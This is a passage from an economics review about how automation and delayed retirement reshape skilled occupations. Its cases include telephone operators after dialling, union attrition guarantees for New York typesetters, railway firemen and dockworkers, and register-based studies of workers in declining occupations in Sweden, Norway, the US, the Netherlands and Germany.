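Openings for young people also depend on how many older people leave their jobs. The share of Americans aged 55 and over with a job rose from about 30% in the mid-1990s to 40% in 2018. In *The Impact of the Retirement Slowdown on the U.S. Youth Labor Market*, Mohnen (2019) estimated how this affected people aged 22 to 30 between 1980 and 2017.

Mohnen predicted retirements from each commuting zone's age structure at the start of a decade. A simple comparison of places would mislead, because a booming local economy employs more people of every age. A place with many 60-year-olds will have more retirements over the next ten years than a place with many 50-year-olds, whatever happens to its economy. Much of the difference in age structure comes from birth patterns decades earlier. The method works if age structure affects young people's jobs only through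 retirements.

When the employment rate of people over 55 was one percentage point higher, the share of young workers in high-skill jobs was 0.6 points lower and the share in low-skill jobs was 0.5 points higher. Young people's wages were 3.3% lower after ten years. By this estimate, later retirement explains 30% of the rise in the share of young workers in low-skill jobs since 1980. The published version, Mohnen (2025), found no significant effect on whether young people had a job, but they had worse jobs and changed jobs less often.

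In Mohnen's model, a larger supply of experienced people lowers what young people can earn in high-skill jobs, and some of them choose other work. The mechanism is pay, rather than older workers occupying posts that young people would otherwise have filled. Mohnen cites earlier studies of countries and states that found little crowding out, but also studies of European pension reforms in which firms with more delayed retirements hired fewer young people. Bianchi and Paradisi (2026) similarly describe ageing workforces inside firms as a shift in fortunes between generations. These studies do not concern automation, but later retirement also lowers a profession's exit rate, which affects entry as described earlier.

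### The switch to dialling

All these studies infer the role of technology, but for American telephone operators, both the technology and the date it arrived in each city are known. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traces what happened to the women who did this work and to those who came after them.

Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 they made up about 4% of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women who worked. Feigenbaum and Gross class the job as middle-skill. It paid better than factory work, and a later official description listed a high school education among the requirements. Mechanical switches let callers dial local numbers themselves. Automation was partial, because operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. But engineers at AT&T, which dominated the industry, expected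 it to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%.

AT&T's regional companies converted their networks one exchange at a time, and smaller cities usually switched all at once. The switch took a few minutes, after two to three years of preparation. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dialling in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changes from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

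They compared how young women's work changed between censuses in cities that switched to dialling and in cities that had not. This isolates the effect of dialling if young women's work would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. They allowed trends to differ by city size because larger cities switched earlier. They found similar employment trends before the switch, and company records suggest that AT&T automated because manual switchboards could not cope with a growing network, not because of local labour market conditions.

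After a city automated its telephone service, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators there fell by 50% to 80%, with no sign of a delay. National figures for the telephone industry show that the occupation aged.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 73,000 | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| Share who were white, American-born women aged 16–25 | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |
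| Share who were married | 8% | 12% | 23% | 40% |

Between 1930 and 1940, the total number of operators fell by 16%. The number of young women in the second row fell by 61%, from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of all other operators grew by almost half. The remaining work was more complex and suited experienced staff. The Depression may also have contributed by discouraging resignations.

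### Later cohorts found other work

Turnover among operators was as high as 40% a year, according to internal AT&T memos, so automation closed off more careers than it eliminated jobs. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators would hire 40 women a year, or 400 in a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the loss of these jobs may have removed a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of women in the generations most affected.

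Yet young women in cities that had switched were about as likely to have a job as those elsewhere. The estimated change in their employment rate is close to zero but imprecise. Feigenbaum and Gross could rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs only at slightly above the 10% significance level, which is weaker evidence than economists usually require.

Telephone operating's share of young women's employment fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial and typing work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8. Women aged 21 to 25 often moved into secretarial jobs with similar pay. Those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to become waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages within occupations, but they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

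Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not previously employed any in their city. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new work for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Young women entering the workforce could avoid the effects of automation only if other employers wanted to hire them. In cities where the Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after the switch. New jobs also replaced the lost ones more slowly in manufacturing cities, where most of the work went to men.

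### Incumbents did worse

Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,500 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, to find out what happened to women who were already in the job. Most women changed their name when they married, which makes them difficult to trace, so the researchers used FamilySearch, a genealogy site whose users attach census records to their ancestors' pages.

They matched operators with other working women of similar age, background and family situation from the same neighbourhood. They then measured how much the operators' later lives differed from their neighbours', and compared this difference between cities that switched and cities that did not. This removes the effects of events that affected all working women in a city, and of lasting differences between operators and other women. The table gives the effect ten years later, in percentage points.

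| Age at the first census | Still a telephone operator | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 |

The fall in employment is statistically significant only for the oldest group. Operators of all ages who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying one. Few found other work in the telephone industry or moved to private switchboards in hotels and offices, although the number of operators outside the industry rose from 23,000 to 41,000 during the 1930s.

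These effects look small because most young operators would have left within ten years anyway. Overall, the switch reduced an incumbent's chance of remaining an operator by about a third, while the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, so even this abrupt change reduced entry more than it removed incumbents. The incumbents still fared worse, because a woman of 35 had spent years learning a job that few other employers offered, while a woman of 18 could train as a typist. Current fears about AI, by contrast, centre on the young.

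### Resignation or dismissal

A census taken every ten years cannot show how people left an occupation. A woman listed as an operator in 1920 and without a job in 1930 might have resigned to marry in 1921 or lost her job in 1929. Many other women who worked as operators were never listed as operators in any census. At 40% annual turnover, the average stay is two and a half years, so roughly three in four of the women who did the job would have started and left between two censuses. Registers that record people's jobs every year avoid much of this problem.

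In principle, AT&T could have relied almost entirely on attrition. If 40% of operators leave each year and the company stops hiring three years before the switch, 22% remain (0.6³), close to the 20% implied by the engineers' forecast of an 80% reduction. Since AT&T was usually the only large employer of operators in a city, leaving the company generally meant leaving the occupation too. But the switchboards needed a full staff until the moment the new equipment took over, so the company would have had to fill the gaps with temporary workers. Long-serving operators also left less often than average, so they were the ones likely to remain at the end.

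Some women did lose their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities, and 33 worked in other industries. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed, and then earned less than before.

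## Union agreements that left automation to retirement and resignation

In a few other skilled trades, a union contract or an arbitrator's ruling guaranteed in advance that existing workers could stay until they resigned or retired, while employers automated and stopped recruiting. Employers had to pay surplus staff for years, but they avoided a conflict that might have delayed automation. Unlike a census, these settlements specify which workers could stay and what employers got in return.

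### Newspaper typesetters in New York

Until the 1970s, New York's newspaper printers set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line of text in hot lead. They served apprenticeships of four to six years, and their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, largely controlled who could work in the composing room.

Computers could do much of the work of typesetting by the early 1960s, and newspapers without unions hurried to install them. In New York, a dispute over pay and automation kept newspapers off the streets for 114 days in 1962–63 (Sherman, *The Long Goodbye*, 2012). The publishers won the right to set type from punched tape, but had to share the savings with the unions. In 1965, the publishers bargained away their right to new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). When the *New York Post* tried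 to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half the wage savings, and the *Post* gave up the computer (*Time*, "Newsmen v. Printers").

By 1974 the union had lost much of this power. When it struck the *Daily News* in May, the paper could still print two million copies a day without its printers. Helen Zalph, who worked there, recalled in the History Matters interview *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* that members of other unions crossed the picket line and did some of the printers' work. She doubted that the strikers would get their jobs back.

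Yet in July the union's president, Bertram Powers, secured an eleven-year contract with a job guarantee that had no end date. It covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41. In return, the publishers could automate as much as they liked. The *Times* retired its 160 Linotypes in July 1978.

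According to *Cold Type*, Hochwald's (1988) anthropological study of the city's newspapers, the printers also gave up the right to strike or support another union's strike, and they let managers choose whom to retrain without regard to seniority. Substitutes, who used to turn up before a shift hoping for work, received regular jobs if they were working when the contract took effect, and nobody joined after them. The newspapers had taken on no younger apprentices since the 1960s.

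The guarantee kept the printers employed but did not preserve their occupation. Former Linotype operators typed advertisements into terminals, while colleagues pasted computer-printed columns onto pages. The newspapers hired programmers, systems analysts and data-entry clerks, who belonged to the Newspaper Guild, the union of journalists and office staff. Outside the newspapers, mostly women took the new keyboard jobs connected with the industry, which were low-paid and not unionized.

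### How the typesetters' numbers fell

In 1981 Zalph said that the *Daily News* composing room had half as many printers as when the new system began, and that they were doing almost double the work. On that estimate, each printer produced nearly four times as much. About 9% of the printers left each year if Zalph was counting from 1974, or more if the count started later, including those who took a bonus to leave.

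Sherman found that one printer with a 1974 guarantee was still on the *Times* payroll in 2012. At a constant exit rate of 8%, about 34 of the original 810 would have remained after 38 years. A constant rate is a poor guide over such a long period because the members of a workforce that takes no new members age together and eventually all reach retirement.

In the first years, though, the guarantee gave older printers a reason to stay. When Hochwald interviewed 35 of them in the early 1980s, their average age was 62, and the oldest was still working at 84. Eighteen of the 35 could already have retired, but their pay was about double what their pensions would have been.

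The publishers offered a bonus for leaving early, with larger sums for younger men. Suppose a printer earns $30,000 a year, would receive a pension of $15,000 and intends to work for five more years. Retiring now would cost the printer $75,000 in income. If the newspaper has no work for the printer, it saves $150,000 in wages. Leaving aside interest and the value of free time, any bonus between those amounts makes both sides better off. But if the printer still does work worth half the salary, the newspaper gains only $75,000 from the departure, so no bonus can benefit both.

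Most of those who accepted the bonus were younger regular printers, who were also more willing to start again elsewhere. This reduced numbers but left behind an older group with too little to do. Some took turns going home early while colleagues clocked them out. Those who stayed also worried about what would happen when the contract ran out in 1984, but the publishers then renewed it with the guarantee intact.

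Printers in the city's commercial print shops belonged to the same union but had no job guarantee, so they shared the remaining work by rotation. After about nine months in a job, long enough to qualify for state unemployment insurance, a printer volunteered to give up the job to a colleague whose benefits had expired. A union fund raised the income of those out of work to about 80% of what they would have earned. About 1,200 printers took part. Working printers contributed about 16% of their wages to the fund, so they, rather than employers, largely paid for the adjustment.

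### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The oldest printer Hochwald met had started out on the railways and saw a warning in what happened there: "When Diesel engines replaced steam, the firemen were laid off." In the 1960s, however, arbitrators tried to arrange something less harsh than layoffs.

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the fire burning and watched the boiler. Diesels have no fire, but union agreements still required American railways to carry firemen on them. In November 1959 the companies demanded the right to decide when to use firemen on freight trains and in yards, but not on passenger trains. They claimed that this and other outdated work rules wasted more than $500 million a year. okthepk.ca's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* notes that the Canadian railways had already won this argument, after two strikes and a Royal Commission.

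In 1960 both sides agreed to a presidential commission with five members from labour, five from management and five neutrals. According to the Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), the commission considered firemen unnecessary except on passenger trains. It proposed to eliminate most of their positions gradually through attrition, but firemen with less seniority would be laid off with benefits.

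The dispute continued until 1963, when Congress ordered compulsory arbitration to prevent a national strike. Congress had never done so before, according to Presidential Emergency Board 177's *PEB 177 Report*. The National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964) records that the arbitrators issued their award on 26 November 1963. They set procedures for reducing the number of firemen but returned the size of the rest of the train crew to local negotiations.

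The arbitrators found that 90% of the firemen on diesels in freight and yard service were unnecessary. According to the court opinion in vLex's *Bangor and Aroostook R*, the arbitrators let the railways eliminate these positions only by attrition, to spare thousands of employees hardship. They kept the other 10% for unusual situations.

The union had about 27,800 members on the major railways, mostly firemen and people in related jobs, according to Presidential Emergency Board 164's *PEB 164 Report*. A group that loses 8% of its members each year takes nearly 28 years to shrink by 90%. Promotion could speed this up, because firemen commonly became locomotive engineers. Even so, the process would probably have taken more than a few years, and the award did not last that long. In *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, Corcoran (1970) was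 still ruling on lawsuits from 1966 about how many people the railways had to employ after the award ended.

A promise to rely on attrition therefore protects workers only while it is in force. New York's printers had a guarantee that outlasted their contract, but the firemen had to fight over staffing again when their award expired.

### Dockworkers on the Pacific coast

West Coast dockworkers reached a negotiated settlement on 18 October 1960. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won detailed rules about how to load and unload ships. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) lists the rules that employers wanted to change. Some limited the weight of each sling load, while others set the size of work gangs or required dockworkers to handle the same goods more than once.

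The text in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and direct the work, provided they followed safety rules. In exchange, the employers paid into a fund for the workers. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* describes the benefits as protection against the effect of machines on dockworkers' daily work and job security.

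Not all dockworkers received that protection. According to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, only "A" men, who were fully registered union members, could claim all the benefits. "B" men, who were partially registered, could claim ordinary welfare and holiday benefits, but employers called on them only when the "A" list was exhausted. If machines reduced the number of workers a ship needed, "B" men would be the first to go without work, and no employer would have to dismiss them.

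Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967, helped negotiate the agreement that he assessed in his 1979 history. Air Freight News quotes his conclusion that dockworkers had mostly accepted the machines, partly because the machines made the work easier, and that the workers' setback had been temporary. In 1971, when job security was again in dispute, 15,000 dockworkers began their first coastwide strike in 23 years.

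The same bargain reappeared about four decades later. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reported on a proposed contract under which 400 or more clerks would lose their positions to new technology. Employers promised to retrain them and guaranteed every unionised dockworker a job until retirement. The union would shrink only as members retired over the following decades. It might grow in the short term, because employers also agreed to bring some non-union planning work under its control. Employers expected container traffic to double within ten years, which made it much easier to find other work for the clerks.

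### Why employers agreed

Each union's bargaining power had a different source. Dockworkers had work rules that employers wanted to buy out. The government would not tolerate a railroad shutdown, so arbitrators granted firemen protection even though they had lost the argument about whether trains needed them. New York's printers had the weakest position, because the *Daily News* could already publish without them. But publishers who had lived through the 1962–63 stoppage still placed some value on the printers' agreement to give up the right to strike.

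Pilots' unions tried to preserve the job of flight engineer, the third member of many cockpit crews, who sat behind the two pilots and looked after the aircraft's systems. The first Boeing 737s, in the late 1960s, had far more automation than earlier airliners but still flew with three people, partly because of union policy. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the American pilots' union ALPA, presents this as a matter of safety, since a third person could help if a pilot fell ill or the workload became too heavy. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that the unions also objected when Boeing designed the 757 and 767 for two pilots. Such resistance can give existing workers several more years in the job, but unless the union also negotiates guarantees, they have no claim to another job once the resistance fails.

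A larger productivity gain saves employers more money, so they can afford to promise workers more, but it also leaves them with more surplus workers to pay for longer. If each printer can do four times as much and the amount of work stays the same, three-quarters of the printers are surplus. If 8% of the remaining printers leave each year, attrition takes almost 17 years to remove the surplus.

An older workforce limits the cost of guaranteeing jobs for life. Sherman describes most of the printers who struck in 1962 as men in their forties. By 1974 they would have been in their fifties, so the guarantee covered perhaps ten years until the usual retirement age, although many stayed longer. The same promise to a 25-year-old could last forty years. Employers should therefore find such guarantees cheapest in professions that have recruited few young people for some time. In a young profession,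 they would probably insist on a time limit or exclude recent recruits.

Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, link the spread of computerised typesetting to a steady decline in profit margins after the Second World War, which pushed large printing firms to adopt it. Low profits thus make automation more urgent, but they also make it harder to keep paying the workers it leaves with nothing to do.

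### Closures and buyouts

A guarantee from one employer is worth little if that employer closes. In 1966, three struggling New York newspapers merged to form the *World Journal Tribune*. The publishers insisted on cutting 400 printers' jobs, and Powers, who later negotiated the lifetime guarantees, agreed. According to Time, the printers received eight weeks' severance pay instead of the three in the original terms. The merged newspaper closed in May 1967. The 1974 contract came too late for these printers, but it could hardly have saved their jobs at newspapers that were going out of business.

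Owners can also use the threat of closure to reopen an existing guarantee. In 2009 the New York Times Company, which then owned the *Boston Globe*, wanted $20 million in savings from the paper's unions. NPR's *Paper's Owner Strikes Deal With 6 Out Of 7 Unions* (2009) reported that the largest union was holding out, largely because the company wanted it to give up job guarantees. Fox News described these as lifetime guarantees, which the *Globe* said it had to end to survive. They covered editorial, advertising and business staff, so typesetters were not the only workers to face this difficulty.

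A solvent employer that doesn't want to wait can pay people to leave. CWA, the union that the typographers had joined in 1986, reported that after a long dispute at Detroit's newspapers, about 90 workers with lifetime guarantees were offered a lump sum and continued health care. If all of them accepted, the lump sums alone would cost $6.3 million. In 2004 the New York Times offered a similar incentive to press operators who volunteered to leave. It announced that it would cut pressroom staffing by nearly half in two phases, making the larger cut immediately (New York Times, 2004).

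Railway telegraphers, by contrast, had no right to keep their jobs. They went on strike against the Chicago and North Western Railway during the Kennedy administration, and the arbitrator ruled that the company had to discuss layoffs with the union but could make the final decision. Time's *An End to Featherbedding* reports the telegraphers' compensation, which was generous compared with what the printers of the *World Journal Tribune* received.

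| Workers | How they left | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| *World Journal Tribune* printers | Dismissal | Eight weeks' pay |
| Chicago and North Western telegraphers | Dismissal, with 90 days' notice | 60% of annual earnings for up to five years |
| Detroit newspaper workers with lifetime guarantees | Voluntary early retirement | $70,000, plus health care for five years or until age 70, whichever came first |

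A dismissed telegrapher could collect at most the equivalent of three years' earnings. Paying this was cheaper for a railway than keeping a surplus employee who intended to stay more than three years. Layoffs can therefore be cheaper than attrition even with generous compensation, especially when the surplus workers are young.

### From typesetting to AI

Historians and officials recorded these cases because they produced an agreement or an award. The cases show that attrition can substantially reduce a skilled workforce, even when a machine takes over most of its work, but they do not show how often employers choose it. There were other arrangements of this kind. A Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin (1971) discusses attrition on the railways alongside early retirement plans and a guaranteed annual wage for New York dockworkers. But a survey of such plans leaves out workers who had no union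 or whose union lost.

These cases also involved strong unions, so they are a poor guide to professions in which few people bargain collectively. A software developer or freelance translator without a union may benefit from an employer's reluctance to dismiss staff, but has no contract to stop the employer from changing its mind when profits fall or the software improves.

A recent dispute at the *New York Times* partly resembles the earlier ones. Management decided to shrink the art production team, which adjusts the tone and colour of photographs, and offered voluntary buyouts for nine employees. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Union Urges Management to Reconsider 9 Art Department Cuts*, the union objected that software would do their work and connected the cuts to the newspaper's growing use of AI. The *Times* denied this and said the team would use standard tools that had existed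 for years. In 1974, by contrast, the union and the publishers agreed on what the computers were for and settled the terms before the *Times* switched to computerised typesetting.

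## What happens to people already in a declining occupation

New York's printers kept their jobs because their union had negotiated a guarantee. Most people in shrinking occupations have no such guarantee, so what happens to them depends on whether they can keep their job, find other work or afford to retire. Economists can now use official records of jobs and earnings to follow the same people for decades. The average losses are modest, but some groups lose much more.

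### Swedish careers from 1985 to 2013

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses population registers to track the employment and earnings of about 877,000 people in Sweden in every year up to 2013. All of them had a job in 1985 and were then aged 25 to 36. The paper counts an occupation as declining if it had shrunk by at least 25% in the United States since the mid-1980s. Examples include typists, office telephone operators and clothing seamstresses. In 1985, 13% of Swedish employees worked in occupations that later declined.

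Decline in Swedish occupations is defined with American figures because Sweden changed its occupational codes in the 1990s, and the new ones often merge small, shrinking occupations with larger ones. The American handbook lists typists, whose numbers fell sharply, separately from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The two countries' trends are also closely correlated. The 25% threshold excludes smaller falls, which might only reflect errors in matching occupations over time. Stricter thresholds usually produced larger losses.

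Men in declining occupations had scored lower on the army's tests of cognitive ability and of traits such as coping with stress, so Edin and colleagues compared workers of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. This removed most of the difference in test scores. In a stricter comparison, they also accounted for the occupation's typical career earnings, its past growth in Sweden, the official American forecast of its growth, and its broad occupational group and industry.

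| Workers in declining occupations compared with others | Similar people | Similar people in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the occupation by 2013 | About 33% lower | About 20% lower |
| Cumulative earnings, 1986–2013 | 5% lower | 2% lower |
| Time in employment, 1986–2013 | 6 months less | 2 months less |
| Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation in 2013 | 11 points lower | 4.5 points lower |

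The losses in the last column are smaller partly because the occupations in that comparison differed less in how far they shrank.

Edin and colleagues regard the estimated losses of 2% to 5% as an upper bound, because part of the gap probably reflects gains from new technology among workers in other occupations. The estimates could also be too low, because people leaving a declining occupation may push down pay in the occupations they move to. When the economists dropped the groups that mixed declining and non-declining occupations, the estimated losses rose slightly, to between 3% and 6%. Declines that they could link to a specific technology did not cost workers significantly more or less than other declines.

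The losses built up slowly, and in the stricter comparison none appeared in the first five to ten years. Annual losses were largest during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s, when other jobs were hard to find.

### Norway and the United States

*Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 25% threshold to 1.1 million employees aged 22 to 45 in 2007 and followed them until 2024. The declining group included secretaries and assemblers, but also graphic artists, photographers and technical illustrators. Relative to their starting pay, workers in this group earned 4.7% less over the period than comparable workers, a loss of roughly one year's pay.

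The Norwegian estimate is less certain than it looks. In Barth and colleagues' supplemental appendix, the loss relative to starting pay appears only when workers are compared within the same industry, and even then it narrowly misses statistical significance. The loss in kroner, about one million, is statistically significant. The same people also worked 0.4 fewer years, but this difference almost disappears after adjusting for age, education and other personal characteristics.

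The same economists followed more than 2.4 million workers in the United States by linking the 2000 census to employment and earnings records up to 2020 (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, 2026). Those who started in a declining occupation earned about 5% less over the period, although they worked slightly more quarters. Their loss must therefore have come from lower earnings while working, whereas in Sweden some of the loss came from time without a job. One possible reason is that Americans were less able to afford to wait for a suitable job, but the comparison does not test this.

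Barth and colleagues also found that whether the head of the household had been in a growing or a shrinking occupation in 2000 mattered much less for the occupations that the workers' children later entered. This is encouraging, although children can avoid a parent's declining occupation and still suffer from the family's lower income.

### Why the lowest earners lose most

In Sweden, workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8% to 11% of their cumulative earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of employment. Edin and colleagues explain why a simple theory of occupational choice predicts the opposite, using an example of two occupations, typist and cashier, in which demand for typists falls.

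In a hypothetical example, typing and one other job each pay between $20,000 and $60,000 depending on ability, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. Everyone chooses the job that pays them more. Typists' pay then drops by 20%.

Suppose typists' pay falls by 20% and changing occupation costs nothing. A weak typist who earned $22,000 would now earn $17,600. She could earn between $20,000 and $22,000 as a cashier, so she switches and loses at most $2,000, or 9%. The best typists see their pay fall from $60,000 to $48,000. They could earn anywhere from $20,000 to $60,000 as cashiers, and only those who would earn more than $48,000 switch. If potential cashier pay is spread evenly over each range, 70% of the best typists stay and lose 20%. Including those who switch, the best typists lose 17% on average, compared with less than 5% for the weak ones.

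A switching cost that is the same for everyone does not reverse this pattern. The result changes if people who would be good at the new job also find one more quickly. Suppose the search costs a weak cashier the equivalent of $6,000 a year but a strong one only $1,000. After that cost, the weak typist would keep at most $16,000 as a cashier, so she stays in typing and loses 20%. A top typist who could earn $55,000 as a cashier switches, keeps $54,000, and loses 10%.

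Some typists also lose their jobs and have to search for new ones even if they want to keep typing. If the search costs the weak typist $6,000 in either occupation, a cashier's job at $21,000 leaves her with $15,000, while another typing job leaves her with $11,600. She becomes a cashier, but her income has fallen by 32%, more than that of a colleague who kept her job. In this version of the model, the weakest typists leave because they have lost their jobs and the strongest leave because they have better options, so those in the middle are the most likely to stay.

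The Swedish results broadly fit this last version. Both the lowest and the highest earners were less likely to remain in a declining occupation than those in the middle, although the estimate for the highest earners is imprecise. People who stayed did no worse than people who left, which would be surprising if everyone who left had chosen to. The model is still only an interpretation, because the measure of who remained does not distinguish between reasons for leaving.

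### Switching to another occupation

Few workers spent a long career in one occupation, even where employment held up. Only 29% of the Swedish sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985; the rest had switched or were not working. For every 10% that an occupation shrank relative to others, a worker's chance of still being in it fell by roughly 7% to 10%, while career earnings fell by only about 1%. Departures probably also helped those who stayed, because fewer people were competing for the remaining work.

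Some workers in a declining occupation have no good alternative. In *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, Ek (2025) measured how much worse off workers would expect to be in their best alternative occupation. Generalists, who had good alternatives, were more likely than specialists to leave routine work, and their wages later grew about as fast as those of similar people who had started in non-routine jobs. Specialists in routine work mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly.

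Members of skilled professions have often trained for years in skills that few other employers need. Edin and colleagues note that the declines they studied largely spared the most skilled occupations, but they warn that professionals with specialised skills could lose more in future. Even a tax lawyer with excellent general abilities may owe most of her salary to knowing tax law.

Average losses are small, but American evidence on where people go is less reassuring. *Trapped in Declining Occupations* (Song, Brand and colleagues) examined moves between 2000 and 2020. People in declining occupations changed occupation more often than people in stable ones, but many moved to another declining occupation, and nearly 60% moved down. Almost half of those who went from a declining occupation to a growing one moved up.

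### Unemployment, retraining and early retirement

Swedes in declining occupations were only slightly more likely than others ever to become unemployed, but they spent 20 to 50 more days unemployed between 1992 and 2013. They were also more likely to enter a state retraining programme. Edin and colleagues attribute about a third of the lost employment to unemployment and just under a tenth to retraining. The rest may be time spent on private courses, looking for work without benefits, or outside the labour force, but the registers do not distinguish between these.

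Even less of the loss appears in unemployment records for the lowest-paid third. These workers spent 63 more days unemployed than they otherwise would have, about 20% above the average. But unemployment and retraining together account for only 22% of the 1.16 years of work they lost on the most cautious estimate.

Early retirement accounted for more of the lost employment among people who were in mid-career when the decline began. Swedes aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost between four and eight months of employment, about half of it because they retired slightly earlier. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less than the youngest group, probably because most of them retired before their occupations had shrunk much.

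### When a worker's own employer automates

Occupational figures combine workers whose employers automated with workers whose employers did not. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) separates them using a Dutch survey of firms' spending on outside automation services, such as warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and automated customer service. Spending on automation tends to come in bursts. In the 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues, a firm had an "automation event" if the share of its costs going to automation in one year was at least three times its average in other years. About 29% of the 35,567 firms had one between 2000 and 2016.

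Bessen and colleagues followed employees who had been with their firm for at least three years, and compared them with similar employees at firms that automated later. Employees were more likely to leave after their firm automated. In the fifth year, those still there had a 12.5% chance of leaving, compared with 8.8% in the other group. The published estimate is that employees whose firm automated lost 9% of one year's earnings over five years, or just under 2% of what they would have earned in that time. The loss came mainly from days without work, since daily pay hardly changed for those who had a job.

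The records show that people left but not why. Unemployment benefits rose, which suggests that some people did not leave by choice, but the benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. Early retirement also became more common. By the fifth year, 1.7% of the comparison group had retired early, and automation raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points. Older workers lost more than younger ones, and people in small firms lost more than people in large ones. Investment in computers did not cause similar losses.

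Recent recruits were unaffected, which is surprising because a seniority rule would have made them the first to leave, and employers could have let many of their temporary contracts expire. Bessen and colleagues suggest that newer staff adapt more easily because less of their skill is specific to the firm, or that firms about to automate had already recruited people who suited the new system. If the second explanation is right, the adjustment began with hiring before the firm automated, and a study of existing staff would miss it.

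Firms that automate often keep growing. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that these firms add staff faster than other firms do, but that their growth slows markedly around the time they automate. Automation may also reduce work at competing firms. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found that Dutch industrial firms with robots increased total working hours by about 4% relative to similar firms, while hours fell at rivals without robots.

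Acemoglu and colleagues also show why it matters to follow the same people over time. After a firm adopted robots, its manual workers in routine jobs appeared to earn 5.4% less per hour, and its other workers 3.4% more. Tracking each person reduced these estimates to a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain. Much of the apparent effect arose because firms that adopted robots already employed people with higher earning potential, particularly in jobs robots could not do.

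### German factories kept their workers and hired fewer young people

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses German data that cover both incumbents and newcomers. It estimates each county's exposure to robots between 1994 and 2014 from the industries located there. To separate technical progress from German business conditions, it uses the spread of robots through the same industries in other rich countries.

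Robots had no clear effect on total employment, because growth in services offset losses in manufacturing. Dauth and colleagues divided the lost manufacturing jobs among the groups of people who would otherwise have held them in 2014. Expressed per 100 lost jobs, their estimates are:

| Group | Change in manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers of 1994, at the same plant | +37 |
| Manufacturing workers of 1994, at another plant | −54 |
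| Young people who started work after 1994 | −53 |
| People without a job in 1994 | −19 |
| People who worked in another sector in 1994 | −11 |
| People who worked in another region in 1994 | −1 |

Existing manufacturing workers account for only about 17 of the 100 lost jobs. The other 83 are jobs that newcomers, most of them young, would otherwise have taken. The split is approximate, because neither the total nor the figure for young people is statistically significant under the more cautious of two methods. The figures add up to −101 because of rounding.

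Workers in exposed areas were thus more likely to stay at their original plant, and three-quarters of this effect came from people who had moved to a different occupation there. On average, the new occupations paid better and involved less routine work. For example, a machine operator might have become a technician. But other manufacturers were hiring fewer people (second row of the table), so some workers may have stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

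Dauth and colleagues followed 720,000 manufacturing workers over twenty years and found that robot exposure had little effect on average earnings. Over the whole period, someone in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure earned only 8.7% of one year's pay less than someone at the 25th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. But workers who stayed at their original plant gained, while those who had to leave their plant or industry had significant losses and did not easily recover.

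Employment protection seems to be part of the explanation. In regions with above-average union membership, the effect on staying at the same plant was twice as large. Young people there did not appear to lose out as a result, since the estimated fall in their entry was smaller than in less unionised regions. The total loss of manufacturing jobs was also smaller. These regions may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that unions were the cause.

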